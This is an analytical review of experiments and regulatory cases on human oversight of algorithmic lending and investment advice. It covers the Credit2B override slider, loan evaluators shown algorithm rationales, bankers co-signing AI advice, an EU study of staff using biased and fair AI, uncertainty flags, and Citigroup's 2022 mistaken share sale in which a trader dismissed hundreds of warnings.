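Suppliers give trade credit when they deliver goods now and let a business pay later. These loans usually carry no interest, so the supplier mainly has to decide how much the customer may owe. The company Credit2B collects payment records from its member suppliers and helps them make this decision. Its neural network estimates how likely each customer is to pay on time, turns the estimate into a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line.

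In November 2018, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 428 suppliers to receive a slider that started at the recommended credit line. Staff could drag it left to be more conservative or right to be more aggressive, and were instructed to use their "expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw only the model's number. Credit2B announced the slider to the first group by email and in a webinar, but neither group knew about the experiment.

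The slider mainly gave credit staff the authority to change Credit2B's recommendation. Most suppliers used that recommendation in their loan-approval paperwork, and some let staff depart from it only with a senior manager's consent. Moving the slider changed the credit line in the report itself, so the paperwork matched the decision.

Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers compared what each customer owed with the credit line the model recommended. Before the experiment, the gap between the two averaged about 51% in both groups. Afterwards, it grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. This difference was 13 points when the researchers compared suppliers lending to the same customer in the same month. In the first month, 99% of the suppliers with the slider increased their average gap by more than a fifth, which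 suggests that its use was widespread.

Suppliers did not lend more in total. Loans above the recommended line moved about 49 points further above it, while those below moved about 8 points further below. The smaller change disappeared in the strictest comparison. Staff apparently made a few large increases and offset them with many small cuts. Before the experiment, suppliers had given more than half of their credit to customers in the safest band of scores. They now gave more of it to customers the model scored as riskier.

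### Late payments and new orders

The researchers then followed the customers for two months, giving more weight to those who had received more credit in December 2018. The table shows how much more the results changed at suppliers with the slider than at the others. The first column of results shows the share of credit that went from current to up to 30 days late. The second shows the customers' average credit score from Experian, whose model does not use Credit2B's lending data.

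| Customers | Credit paid late (percentage points) | Experian score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 | +2.8 |
| Private companies without social media accounts | −17.8 | +3.9 |
| Private companies with social media accounts | −4.5 (not significant) | +1.0 (not significant) |
| Companies with publicly traded shares | −1.3 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Customers with many suppliers | +24.9 (weakly significant) | −0.8 (not significant) |

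The slider helped most with private companies that had no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. A model is likely to have the least data on these customers, but a supplier may know them from phone calls, visits and orders. One credit manager noted, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Staff recorded such comments for 18% of the loans with large departures from the model and 6% of those with small ones. Companies without these social media accounts made up only about 11% of the observations on private companies in the analysis of how far suppliers departed from the model.

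Results were worse for customers who bought from many suppliers. Costello and colleagues think staff knowingly accepted more risk to win orders from these customers. Total orders did rise more at suppliers with the slider. The researchers report the difference as 68%, but this is a difference in logarithms, which would mean that orders nearly doubled relative to the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4% to 270%. The order data cover each supplier as a whole, so it is unclear whether the extra orders came from the customers who received more credit.

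If staff were accepting a higher risk of late payment to gain sales, they were making a judgment the model could not make, because it predicts only late payment. The researchers did not measure the profit from the extra orders, so it is unclear whether the added risk was worthwhile.

### Reasons to treat the slider result as an early one

The measure of credit risk leaves out the risk suppliers added when they moved credit toward riskier customers. It starts in December, after that move, and tracks how those customers' scores changed over the next two months. If a supplier moves credit from a customer with a score of 90 to one with a score of 60, and the second customer's score then rises to 65, the measure shows a five-point improvement even though the supplier's money is at greater risk than before. Customers with low scores also have more room to recover. The result is therefore better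 evidence that staff could tell which customers were about to improve than that the slider made lending safer.

Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Late payment fell by 13 points overall, but it rose by 25 points among customers with many suppliers and fell by only 5 points, a statistically insignificant change, among those with few. Separate regressions don't have to average out exactly, but this discrepancy is large. The estimated drop in debts sent to collection agencies, 0.6 percentage points, was as large as the entire share of debts in collection at these suppliers when the experiment began.

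Costello and colleagues had not registered in advance which types of customer they would compare. A machine-learning search later picked out similar groups, but it was based on where staff departed most from the model, not on whether customers paid. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board. The experiment tested a scoring model introduced in 2017, and a newer one might draw on more information about small private companies, which would leave staff with less to add.

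### Loan evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons

The slider let staff depart from the model but didn't help them judge when they should. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested ways to help with that judgment. In their field experiment, human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had (limited or rich) and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale, which made four combinations.

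Asked how the researchers had encouraged "structured disagreement", Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that they had varied whether evaluators saw the main signals behind the algorithm's recommendation. The researchers thus prompted disagreement by showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons and letting them decide whether those reasons made sense. Descriptions of the experiment can give the mistaken impression that someone told the evaluators to be skeptical.

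Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the improvement varied among the four combinations. According to Lu, seeing the rationale helped evaluators disagree with the algorithm in the right cases, but did not make them disagree much more often. Their most useful clue was what Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction, where the factors the algorithm highlights do not fit together. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant but list a steady income and three repaid loans among its main reasons. An evaluator who saw only the recommendation would have no particular reason to look at the application more closely.

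Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm because they weighed the evidence differently, but these disagreements did not improve the joint decisions. This counts against the common argument that human review helps simply because people think differently from a machine.

### Why too much disagreement does harm

Lu said that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. Simple arithmetic shows why it must do so eventually. When the only choices are to approve or refuse, an override is right exactly when the algorithm was wrong. If an evaluator overrides n decisions and the algorithm was wrong in a share p of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

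np − n(1 − p) = n(2p − 1)

Overrides therefore help only if the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases the evaluator picks. Suppose it errs on 100 of 1,000 applications. An evaluator who overrides 40 decisions, 30 of them wrong, fixes 30 errors and introduces 10, for a net gain of 20 correct decisions. An evaluator who overrides 300 can fix at most 100 errors and will introduce at least 200. Overriding cases at random would also do harm, because only one override in ten would be right on average.

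This is why a rationale can be valuable even if it hardly changes the number of overrides. In the first example, an evaluator who still overrides 40 decisions but is right about only 15 leaves the lender with ten more errors than the algorithm alone would have made.

Lu also distinguished between approving someone who later defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. The collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. Lu called this a gain in fairness because a wrongful refusal harms a qualified applicant. This is a limited sense of fairness, since a lender could refuse fewer good applicants overall and still refuse more of them in one group than in another. Lu gave no figures for either error in the interview.

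### More information and explanations together

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a related two-stage experiment at a large Asian microloan company. It varied how much information evaluators received, whether they worked with the machine, and whether the machine explained its recommendations. Evaluators who had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. Neither was enough by itself for evaluators to improve on the machine's decisions.

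The researchers attribute this to what they call active rethinking. When an explanation drew evaluators' attention to a feature they had not considered, they connected it with other facts about the applicant that had been easy to overlook, and sometimes this exposed a mistake by the machine. The explanation may have helped them see which of the many facts to look at again, but they would have had little to connect it to without the extra facts.

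In the abstract of a talk at Hefei University of Technology, Zhang reported that explanations could reduce people's resistance to the machine's recommendations. That is useful if the resistance comes from algorithm aversion, but an explanation that makes a wrong recommendation more convincing could increase automation bias. A bank that adds explanations should therefore check whether its staff catch more errors or only agree with the machine more often.

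The combination of information and explanations also narrowed gender gaps in the decisions. Lu and Zhang found that accuracy improved too. This makes the lower default rate more meaningful, because a lender can also reduce defaults by refusing more people, including many who would have repaid.

In a summary for practitioners, Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people reconsider cases whose features form no consistent pattern. The usual referral system, such as the German bank's yellow light, does nearly the opposite by sending borderline cases to people. If Lu and Zhang are right, a person may add more by reviewing a file with a clear red light but conflicting facts. Their advice is based on one company, but another lender could test it cheaply by sending reviewers some borderline cases and some with conflicting facts.

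The two microloan studies share two authors and used very similar treatments. Their agreement is encouraging, but agreement between unrelated teams working with different lenders would be stronger confirmation.

### Bankers with the final say over investment advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied bankers who have to both advise customers and persuade them. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from an online lending platform, using seven facts about each loan, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income. The network told defaulters from other borrowers about as well as the models in the car-loan study did.

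In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten past loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI. They rated the risk on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest, first on their own and then again after seeing the AI's risk rating. The researchers hid the AI's investment recommendation to discourage copying. They picked two of each banker's answers at random and paid €10 for each correct one. The bankers took about ten minutes in total, or roughly 30 seconds per judgment.

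The bankers moved their recommendations closer to the AI's after seeing its rating, but their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not reduce the quality of the advice. The study found no sign that they improved it, and with only 27 bankers it could have missed a modest loss in accuracy.

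The override formula gives a rough estimate of how well the bankers chose when to disagree. They gave 270 final recommendations, of which about 81 differed from the AI's. Accuracy fell by 3 points, so about 45% of those 81 must have been right. If the AI was wrong on about 30% of the loans, the bankers were better than chance at finding its mistakes, but not good enough to improve accuracy.

On the same assumption, the bankers caught about 45% of the software's errors and wrongly reversed about 24% of its correct answers. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the software errs on more than about 34% of cases, so a reviewer can correct almost half of a machine's errors and still leave its accuracy no better. These figures are estimates from rounded averages, and the bankers were not strictly overriding recommendations, since they had seen only a risk rating.

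### Customers followed the advice more when a banker took part

In October and November 2021, the researchers approached customers at two of the bank's branches. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then received advice and decided again. At least one participant in ten would be paid according to the real outcome of one decision. The analysis covers 130 people and excludes seven who gave the same answer every time.

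The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. The first, with 45 people, received the AI's advice. The second, with 42, received the advice that bankers had produced with the AI, and knew that both had taken part. The remaining 43 received the same joint advice, but the researchers told them only that it came from a banker.

Both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans. The AI and the bankers gave different investment recommendations on two loans, so each must have been right about one of them. The researchers used the most common joint advice for each loan to avoid passing on one banker's unusual opinions. Customers in the second group heard that this advice came from one banker working with AI.

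On the four loans where the two sets of advice were identical, customers followed it 79% of the time if they knew a banker had been involved and 68% if it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjustment for differences in the advice and in customers' first choices, the gap was 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 25). It was 21 points for riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9 for safer ones. The difference between those two estimates could easily be due to chance, although Yang and colleagues give it some weight in their explanation.

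Customers who thought the advice came only from a banker followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI. If people had trusted the joint advice because they expected a banker and an AI to correct each other, they should have followed it more often than a banker's alone. The comparison is not entirely like for like, because the groups told about the AI learned how accurate it was, while the group told only about a banker heard about the banker's experience and financial interest in good investments.

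The researchers estimate that customers in the second group received payoffs about 45% higher than those in the first. That figure can mislead because it is based on the logarithm of each payoff, which gives total losses a lot of weight. For example, if customers kept €100 instead of losing it all in 8 more decisions out of every 100, the log measure would rise by about as much as it did in the experiment, while the average payoff would rise by €8 per decision.

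### Trust without a belief in better advice

A follow-up experiment in 2024 dealt with several of these problems. The researchers recruited 100 German speakers online and analyzed the answers of 87. Everyone received identical advice and was told it was right about 70% of the time. Participants still followed it about 7 percentage points more often when a banker had worked on it. This difference is less than half the effect in the branches, although the two estimates are not significantly different.

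Before learning who would advise them, participants had guessed how accurate each kind of advisor would be. On average, they expected the AI to be right about 70% of the time and a banker less often than that. A belief that bankers were better at predicting defaults therefore doesn't explain why participants followed the joint advice.

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people felt relying on the advisor. Among participants who were unsure of their own choices, a banker's involvement was associated with higher emotional trust, and people with more of it followed the advice more often. But participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so having just followed the advice may have led some to report more trust. The questions about trust in the advisor's competence also did not measure it reliably, which weakens the evidence against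 a role for that kind of trust.

### When a banker's name adds only weight

Customer trust can be a good reason to keep a human involved. Advice doesn't help a customer who ignores it, and in this experiment following it usually benefited the customer. A nervous customer may also be glad to talk to someone, even if the banker cannot improve on the AI's prediction.

The same trust makes bad advice more harmful. Suppose a banker's name leads customers to follow ten more recommendations than they otherwise would. If the advice is right 70% of the time, they make seven better decisions and three worse ones, but at 40% they make four better and six worse. The experiment did not vary the quality of the advice, so it is unknown whether customers would notice bad advice and stop following it. They might not, because their reaction did not seem to depend on how accurate they thought the banker was.

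A bank that earns a fee whenever a customer invests also has a commercial reason to add a banker's name to the AI's advice, because it profits from more persuasive advice whether or not the advice is any better. Customers can't easily find out whether the banker studied the case or spent 30 seconds on it. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the quality of joint advice. To be useful, this monitoring would have to compare the banker's final advice with the AI's recommendation, because checking only the final advice could make the AI's accuracy look like the banker's.

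The customers in the branches made their choices in 2021, when far fewer people had used a conversational AI. Their discomfort with advice from a machine may have faded since then, in which case the banker's name would make less difference. It would also make less difference if people relied more on an AI that gave a confidence level with each prediction, as Yang and colleagues suggest they might.

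### Which change did the work

None of the experiments isolated the effect of telling staff to question the machine. The slider experiment came closest, because it invited staff to use what they knew. But every supplier that received the invitation also received the authority to act on it, so the two effects cannot be separated. Showing the microloan evaluators the algorithm's reasons gave them more information as well as a prompt.

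Reviewers need the authority to change a decision before they can correct it, but authority alone does not seem to be enough. The savings bank's advisors had the final say but did not improve accuracy. They had the same seven facts as the AI and no explanation of its rating, so they had little basis for correcting it. The suppliers' staff also gained authority, and it helped most with customers about whom they probably had information the model lacked. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, evaluators improved on the machine only when they had both more facts and an explanation to direct their attention.

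Better information therefore probably accounted for most of the improvement in decisions. This conclusion comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, including the product, the country and the quality of the software. Pay and fatigue, which seemed to affect the officers in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, may have differed too. A direct test would let all of a bank's reviewers make the final decision and randomly give some extra facts, some explanations and some both.

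The visible presence of a banker made customers more likely to accept the advice, even though the joint advice from the banker and the AI was right no more often than the AI's alone. A bank that keeps bankers because they make customers more willing to accept advice should not take that acceptance as evidence that the bankers are catching errors.

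## A European Commission experiment on whether bank staff correct a biased AI

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly because legislators expect reviewers to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment to test whether reviewers do this. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. They chose borrowers or job applicants with advice from a biased AI, advice from a fair AI, or no AI advice. They followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, and its bias affected whom they chose. However, they did not follow either AI very often, and the stakes were far lower than in a real loan decision.

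Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and in a longer 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

### A loan of €4.30

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In the lending part, an applicant who received a loan got 100 points, worth €4.30, which a project turned into 300. Applicants decided in advance how much they would give back, from nothing to all 300, and chose 108 on average. Everyone who got a loan could repay it, so the game measured only willingness to repay. In the hiring part, the same people added up numbers for five minutes.

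The 705 bank staff each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to lend to. The profiles listed gender, age group, nationality, education, income and an interview score, which actually came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. In most pairs, the two applicants differed in either gender or nationality.

About two-thirds of the staff also saw the AI's grades for each characteristic and for the applicant overall, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses. The biased AI might give a man a plus for his gender and a woman a minus for hers. Staff could ignore the grades. They earned a participation fee plus whatever one of their chosen applicants gave back, so they had a financial reason to pick people who would repay.

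### Building a biased AI and a fair one

Both lending models were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. The researchers trained them to predict which applicants would be among the 30% who gave back the most. The biased model, which they call "generic", used all six facts in the profile. It strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans.

For the fair model, the researchers first tried to reweight the training data, but they could not protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they left both out. This provides only limited fairness, because income or education can partly stand in for gender.

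Leaving out the two facts reduced the model's measured accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants. The staff also chose among the same 528 people whose data had trained the models, so the advice might have been less useful for new applicants.

The researchers warned the first group that relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate, and told the second group that relying on theirs would not. The experiment therefore tested whether people would resist a bias they knew about, which should be easier than discovering one.

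### How often staff followed the advice

Two early descriptions of the study seem to disagree. A conference abstract, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, says that participants followed the AI's advice "in 55% of cases", while EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says they "largely ignored" it. The results in the published paper reconcile these descriptions. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher than the other's, the largest difference the researchers allowed, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

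Participants chose the higher-graded applicant 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They could have reached 55% by following the AI on one pair in ten and choosing at random on the other nine. They therefore largely ignored the grades, but not entirely. Applicants with better grades were more likely to be chosen even after Gaudeul and colleagues accounted for the characteristics behind those grades.

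The repayments, which the longer report gives separately for bank staff, fit this description. The figures are average points repaid on a loan of 100.

| Advice | Number of bank staff | Applicants they chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 109.1 | – |
| Biased AI | 241 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair AI | 239 | 107.2 | 114.9 |

Bank staff chose no better with an AI than without one, and those without one did about as well as if they had chosen at random. Overrides this close to random do more harm than good unless the software is wrong more than half the time.

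### Whose chances changed

Without an AI, bank staff did not significantly favor either gender, either nationality or any age group, but they gave weight to income. The researchers report the AIs' effects on discrimination only for bank and HR staff combined, so those effects may not hold for lending alone.

In the combined group without an AI, participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared among participants with the fair AI, so the gender bias that the fair AI reduced was a bias against men.

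The biased AI shifted choices toward men. According to the conference paper, participants who used it discriminated against women overall. But according to the longer report, the AI mainly offset the existing preference for women, and the grades for gender had only a marginal influence. The reversal from favoring women to favoring men was clearest among male participants.

The results for nationality are easier to interpret. Participants with the biased AI were less likely to choose Italians, and its grades for nationality measurably influenced their choices. The fair AI did not change German participants' bias against Italians.

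Before making any choices, participants stated which kinds of applicant they favored. Those who favored women or Italians chose them more often, with or without an AI, including when the AI was unbiased.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether accurate advice could make a prejudiced person discriminate more. For example, a lender might choose a woman over a man only if she would give back at least 40 points more than he would. If she would give back 140 points and he would give back 120, an accurate AI shows the lender that the gap is 20, so the lender picks the man. Without the AI, the lender might overestimate the gap at 60 and pick the woman. The researchers found no consistent sign of this effect, since participants' preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

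### Company interests and requests for guidance

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from among the participants. In general, they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

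The interviews covered too few people to explain why the other participants chose as they did, and nobody in the experiment was acting for an employer. But the interviews suggest a problem for banks. In the experiment, the biased AI's recommendations would have earned more than the fair one's. If the same were true of a bank's lending model, staff who put profit first would have little reason to override its biased recommendations.

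Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A lender may wait years for that feedback. One German interviewee described a workplace where staff could depart from the AI's recommendation if they had a good justification, such as their impression of the customer's credibility. That rule lets staff use soft information, but it also allows prejudice to affect their decisions.

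Many interviewees believed they were better than the AI at seeing how an applicant's circumstances fitted together. The display may have encouraged this belief, because it graded each characteristic separately even though the model could take combinations into account. The researchers acknowledge that their explanations of the recommendations made the AI look simpler than it was.

### From 43 cents to a real loan

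It is not surprising that the participants' overrides didn't help. Each point was worth 4.3 cents, so a bank employee would have earned only about 43 cents more, on average, by following the biased AI. The participants did not answer to a manager for a bad loan or to a customer for an unfair refusal. They also had no facts that the AI lacked, whereas a real adviser may know, for example, that a severance payment will cover the months before a customer's pension starts.

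The game also gave bank staff little chance to use their professional skills. Income matters in real lending because borrowers need money to repay the loan, but every borrower in the game had enough. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well bank staff judge credit risk.

A more serious problem is that many choices may have been close to random. In the combined group without an AI, a statistical model based mainly on the applicants' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in choices. Some randomness is natural when two applicants are similar, but some participants may also have clicked through without much thought. People who pay little attention to advice will follow a fair AI and a biased one about equally often, so the equal rates are weak evidence that attentive staff would fail to tell the two apart.

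Knowing the customer could also make discrimination worse. At the Chinese small-business lender, officers made less profitable decisions about borrowers from their own province. The researchers warned participants in this experiment about bias, but bank staff may be using a biased model without such a warning.

Evidence from US courts suggests that prejudice can affect overrides even when decisions are serious and decision-makers are accountable. In Kentucky, a risk score was meant to keep more defendants out of jail before trial. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities grew, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that judges in several US jurisdictions often override recommendations to release defendants, which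 increases detention.

*Man and machine* (2026) describes research in which a minority of judges outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out the relevant facts from information it did not have. The sample was only 62 judges, and a bail hearing differs from a loan application in many ways. Still, a bank would be unwise to assume that experience and responsibility are enough to keep prejudice out of its overrides.

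A bank could test whether its reviewers correct bias by comparing approval rates for similar applicants from different groups, first under the software's recommendations and then after review. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", including fairness. If review did not narrow the gap between the groups, it would not meet that standard, however many decisions the reviewers had changed.

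### Withholding an uncertain prediction or adding a warning

One possible response to the interviewees' request for guidance is to have the software indicate when a prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Under selective abstention, the software withholds an uncertain prediction and the lender decides without it. Under selective friction, the lender sees the prediction with a yellow flag.

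They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the estimated chance that the borrower will default. H is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and 1 when p is 50%. The lender sets a limit on H above which a prediction counts as uncertain. With a limit of 0.9, predictions are uncertain when p is between about 32% and 68%.

The invented applicants below show the difference. As in the paper's simplified model, the software predicts "low risk" if the chance of default is under 50%.

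| Applicant | Chance of default | H | Selective abstention | Selective friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.72 | "Low risk" | "Low risk" |
| B | 40% | 0.97 | No prediction | "Low risk" with a yellow flag |
| C | 60% | 0.97 | No prediction | "High risk" with a yellow flag |

For most lenders, the software would instead need to measure how close an applicant is to the lender's own cut-off. If a lender refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default, an applicant at exactly 10% is a borderline case, but H is only 0.47, so the software would treat the prediction as certain.

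Withholding uncertain predictions can put some groups at a disadvantage. Groups with little credit history, or few members in the training data, tend to receive uncertain predictions more often. More of their applications would then go to an unaided loan officer, which can mean a longer wait and a result that depends more on who reads the file. The lender also loses useful information, because a 40% estimate is better than none if it is reasonably accurate.

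Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding predictions could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, which restricts neutral rules that put protected groups at a particular disadvantage. A lender would have to justify the practice, which is difficult when less harmful alternatives exist. They consider the yellow flag easier to defend because everyone stays in the same process and the lender still sees the prediction. They leave open whether the flag leads to better decisions.

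### How prejudice gets past a yellow flag

The flag can give a prejudiced lender an excuse to reject a favorable prediction. Suppose 100 German and 100 Italian applicants all resemble applicant B and are equally likely to default. The software alone would approve all of them. The lender takes the flag more seriously for Italians, and refuses 30 of them but only 10 Germans. Each refusal looks defensible because the software flagged the prediction as uncertain, so the bias becomes visible only when someone compares the two groups.

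The refusals would also make the decisions less accurate. If the 40% estimate is right, refusing the 40 applicants would prevent 16 defaults but turn away 24 people who would have repaid, 18 of them Italian. A flagged prediction is still more likely to be right than wrong if the estimate behind it is sound, so a lender needs additional knowledge to improve on it.

Withholding the prediction would not stop this lender from discriminating either. The same prejudice could influence an unaided decision, and it would be harder to detect unless the bank kept a record of the hidden prediction. The flag differs in that the software has already reached a favorable result and the warning encourages a person to reverse it.

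An override can also help an applicant. For example, a loan officer might approve applicant C after learning that the high-risk prediction was based on a thin credit file. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such overrides are common enough to help disadvantaged groups in general. They cite a study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favor already advantaged people. It is unclear how well the findings about judges apply to lenders.

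Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording how uncertain the model's prediction was, whether the software intervened, and whether and why the lender agreed with the prediction. They also call for research on whether flags lead to different override rates for different groups. Researchers could test this by repeating the Joint Research Centre's experiment with yellow flags on a random selection of the recommendations, preferably with stakes higher than 43 cents.

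## Citigroup's mistaken share sale of 2022: warnings a trader could dismiss

A warning such as the yellow flag helps only if the person who receives it pays attention. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm tried to sell $58 million of shares but created a $444 billion order. The order system issued 711 warnings, and the trader dismissed all the dismissible ones with one click. The firm sold about $1.4 billion of shares by mistake before the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes later.

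Two British regulators investigated and fined the firm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises their financial soundness. Most of what follows comes from the *Final Notice* that each regulator published in 2024. The firm did not dispute the FCA's findings.

### Typing 58 million in the wrong field

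That morning a client asked to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in those shares. To offset part of this risk, the trader set out to sell a basket of European shares. The spreadsheet tool that could work out the basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system.

The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket was over 7,600 times too large. It contained orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

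The trader checked the value, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by a benchmark price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

### What the hard and soft blocks stopped

A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss before sending the order. At 8:56 a.m. the system listed both kinds in a single box. Of the 711 lines, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The box showed 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read them all.

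The box offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the first without reading the whole list.

| Limit | Kind of block | Level on May 2, 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the order for one stock | Hard | $2 billion | Stopped 58 orders, together with the limit below |
| Number of shares in the order for one stock | Hard | 200 million | Stopped 58 orders, together with the limit above |
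| Value of the order for one stock | Soft | $50 million | Trader overrode it |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | Soft | 30% | Trader overrode it |
| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million | Trader overrode it |

The warning about the basket's total value, or "wave notional", should have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list, and the missing data affected it too. Instead of giving a value, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

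A second box then showed the total value of the 291 remaining orders, about $196 billion, and asked the trader to confirm them. The trader clicked "OK". The length of the first list can't explain this mistake, because the second box showed a single total more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Perhaps the trader had stopped looking for errors after seeing the expected 58 million.

### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

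The regulators give two figures for the amount blocked. Hard blocks in the order system stopped $248 billion. The other $196 billion went to CitiSmart, the firm's trading software, which rejected seven orders worth $7 billion because data were missing and some markets were closed for a holiday. The FCA's press release includes those orders when it says that controls blocked $255 billion, but limits on size stopped only the $248 billion.

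| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart began selling, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| CitiSmart did not suspend them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm the trader had chosen also limited the damage. It split each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so when the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

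### The people watching the alerts

Citigroup also had staff who were supposed to notice a mistaken order once it reached CitiSmart. A team called the Algorithmic Service Desk normally watched orders from the firm's own traders. It was understaffed, and one post had been vacant for a year. On May 2 the team was on planned leave. At 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the warnings appeared, it handed its work to the Electronic Execution desk, which mainly watched orders from outside clients.

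Within six seconds of the orders reaching CitiSmart, 284 alerts appeared on the monitoring screen, one for each order above $25 million. Staff could see from the screen that they all came from one trader. The employee covering for the absent team did not report them. When share prices fell, the desk answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause, but did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup. It learned what had happened from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order.

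Another team monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts it should have received about suspended orders, so the team saw only a small part of the problem. The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 9:31 a.m., about 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and the team didn't follow up for four hours.

U.S. Bank also had too few people to handle its alerts, but those alerts needed long investigations. At Citigroup, a reviewer needed only to notice 284 alerts from one trader and make a phone call. A larger team might have done this, but so might one employee who knew what the alerts meant and whom to call.

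The trader was the first to notice the mistake. At 9:07 a.m., while checking a junior colleague's booking, the trader saw that the system measuring the desk's overall risk showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly, instead of a positive one of $1.075 billion. The trader returned to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10.

### Why people click through warnings

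People who often get warnings about harmless orders learn to ignore warnings. Suppose a trader receives 1,000 warnings in a year and two concern real mistakes. Dismissing every warning unread would be right 99.8% of the time and would save a lot of work. The trader would get little feedback that this was a bad habit until one of the two mistakes went through.

*The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the order system may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, because one click cleared a long list of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier case that supports this. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning that some orders would carry a price limit. The limits, applied by mistake after a software change, delayed the trades and caused a small loss. The trader said this warning often appeared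 because of problems with market data and price limits.

The level of the soft limits may have contributed. The client's order on May 2 gave the desk an exposure of more than $1 billion, so a trader could have had good reason to sell a basket worth over $100 million. The system would have warned about that basket too.

This evidence still only suggests a habit. To measure it, the firm would have needed to record how often traders overrode soft blocks and how often they were right to do so. In August 2020, internal auditors had reported that managers of a related share-trading business were not monitoring such overrides, including those in the same order system.

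The FCA criticized the firm for letting traders override the warnings without scrolling through them. Forcing traders to scroll would probably have achieved little. At two seconds a line, reading 711 lines takes about 24 minutes, longer than the whole incident lasted, and a busy trader would be tempted to scroll without reading. Showing the few most serious warnings first would make more sense. A trader could still miss those, as happened with the second box, but would have a realistic chance of reading them.

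### What a hard block gives up

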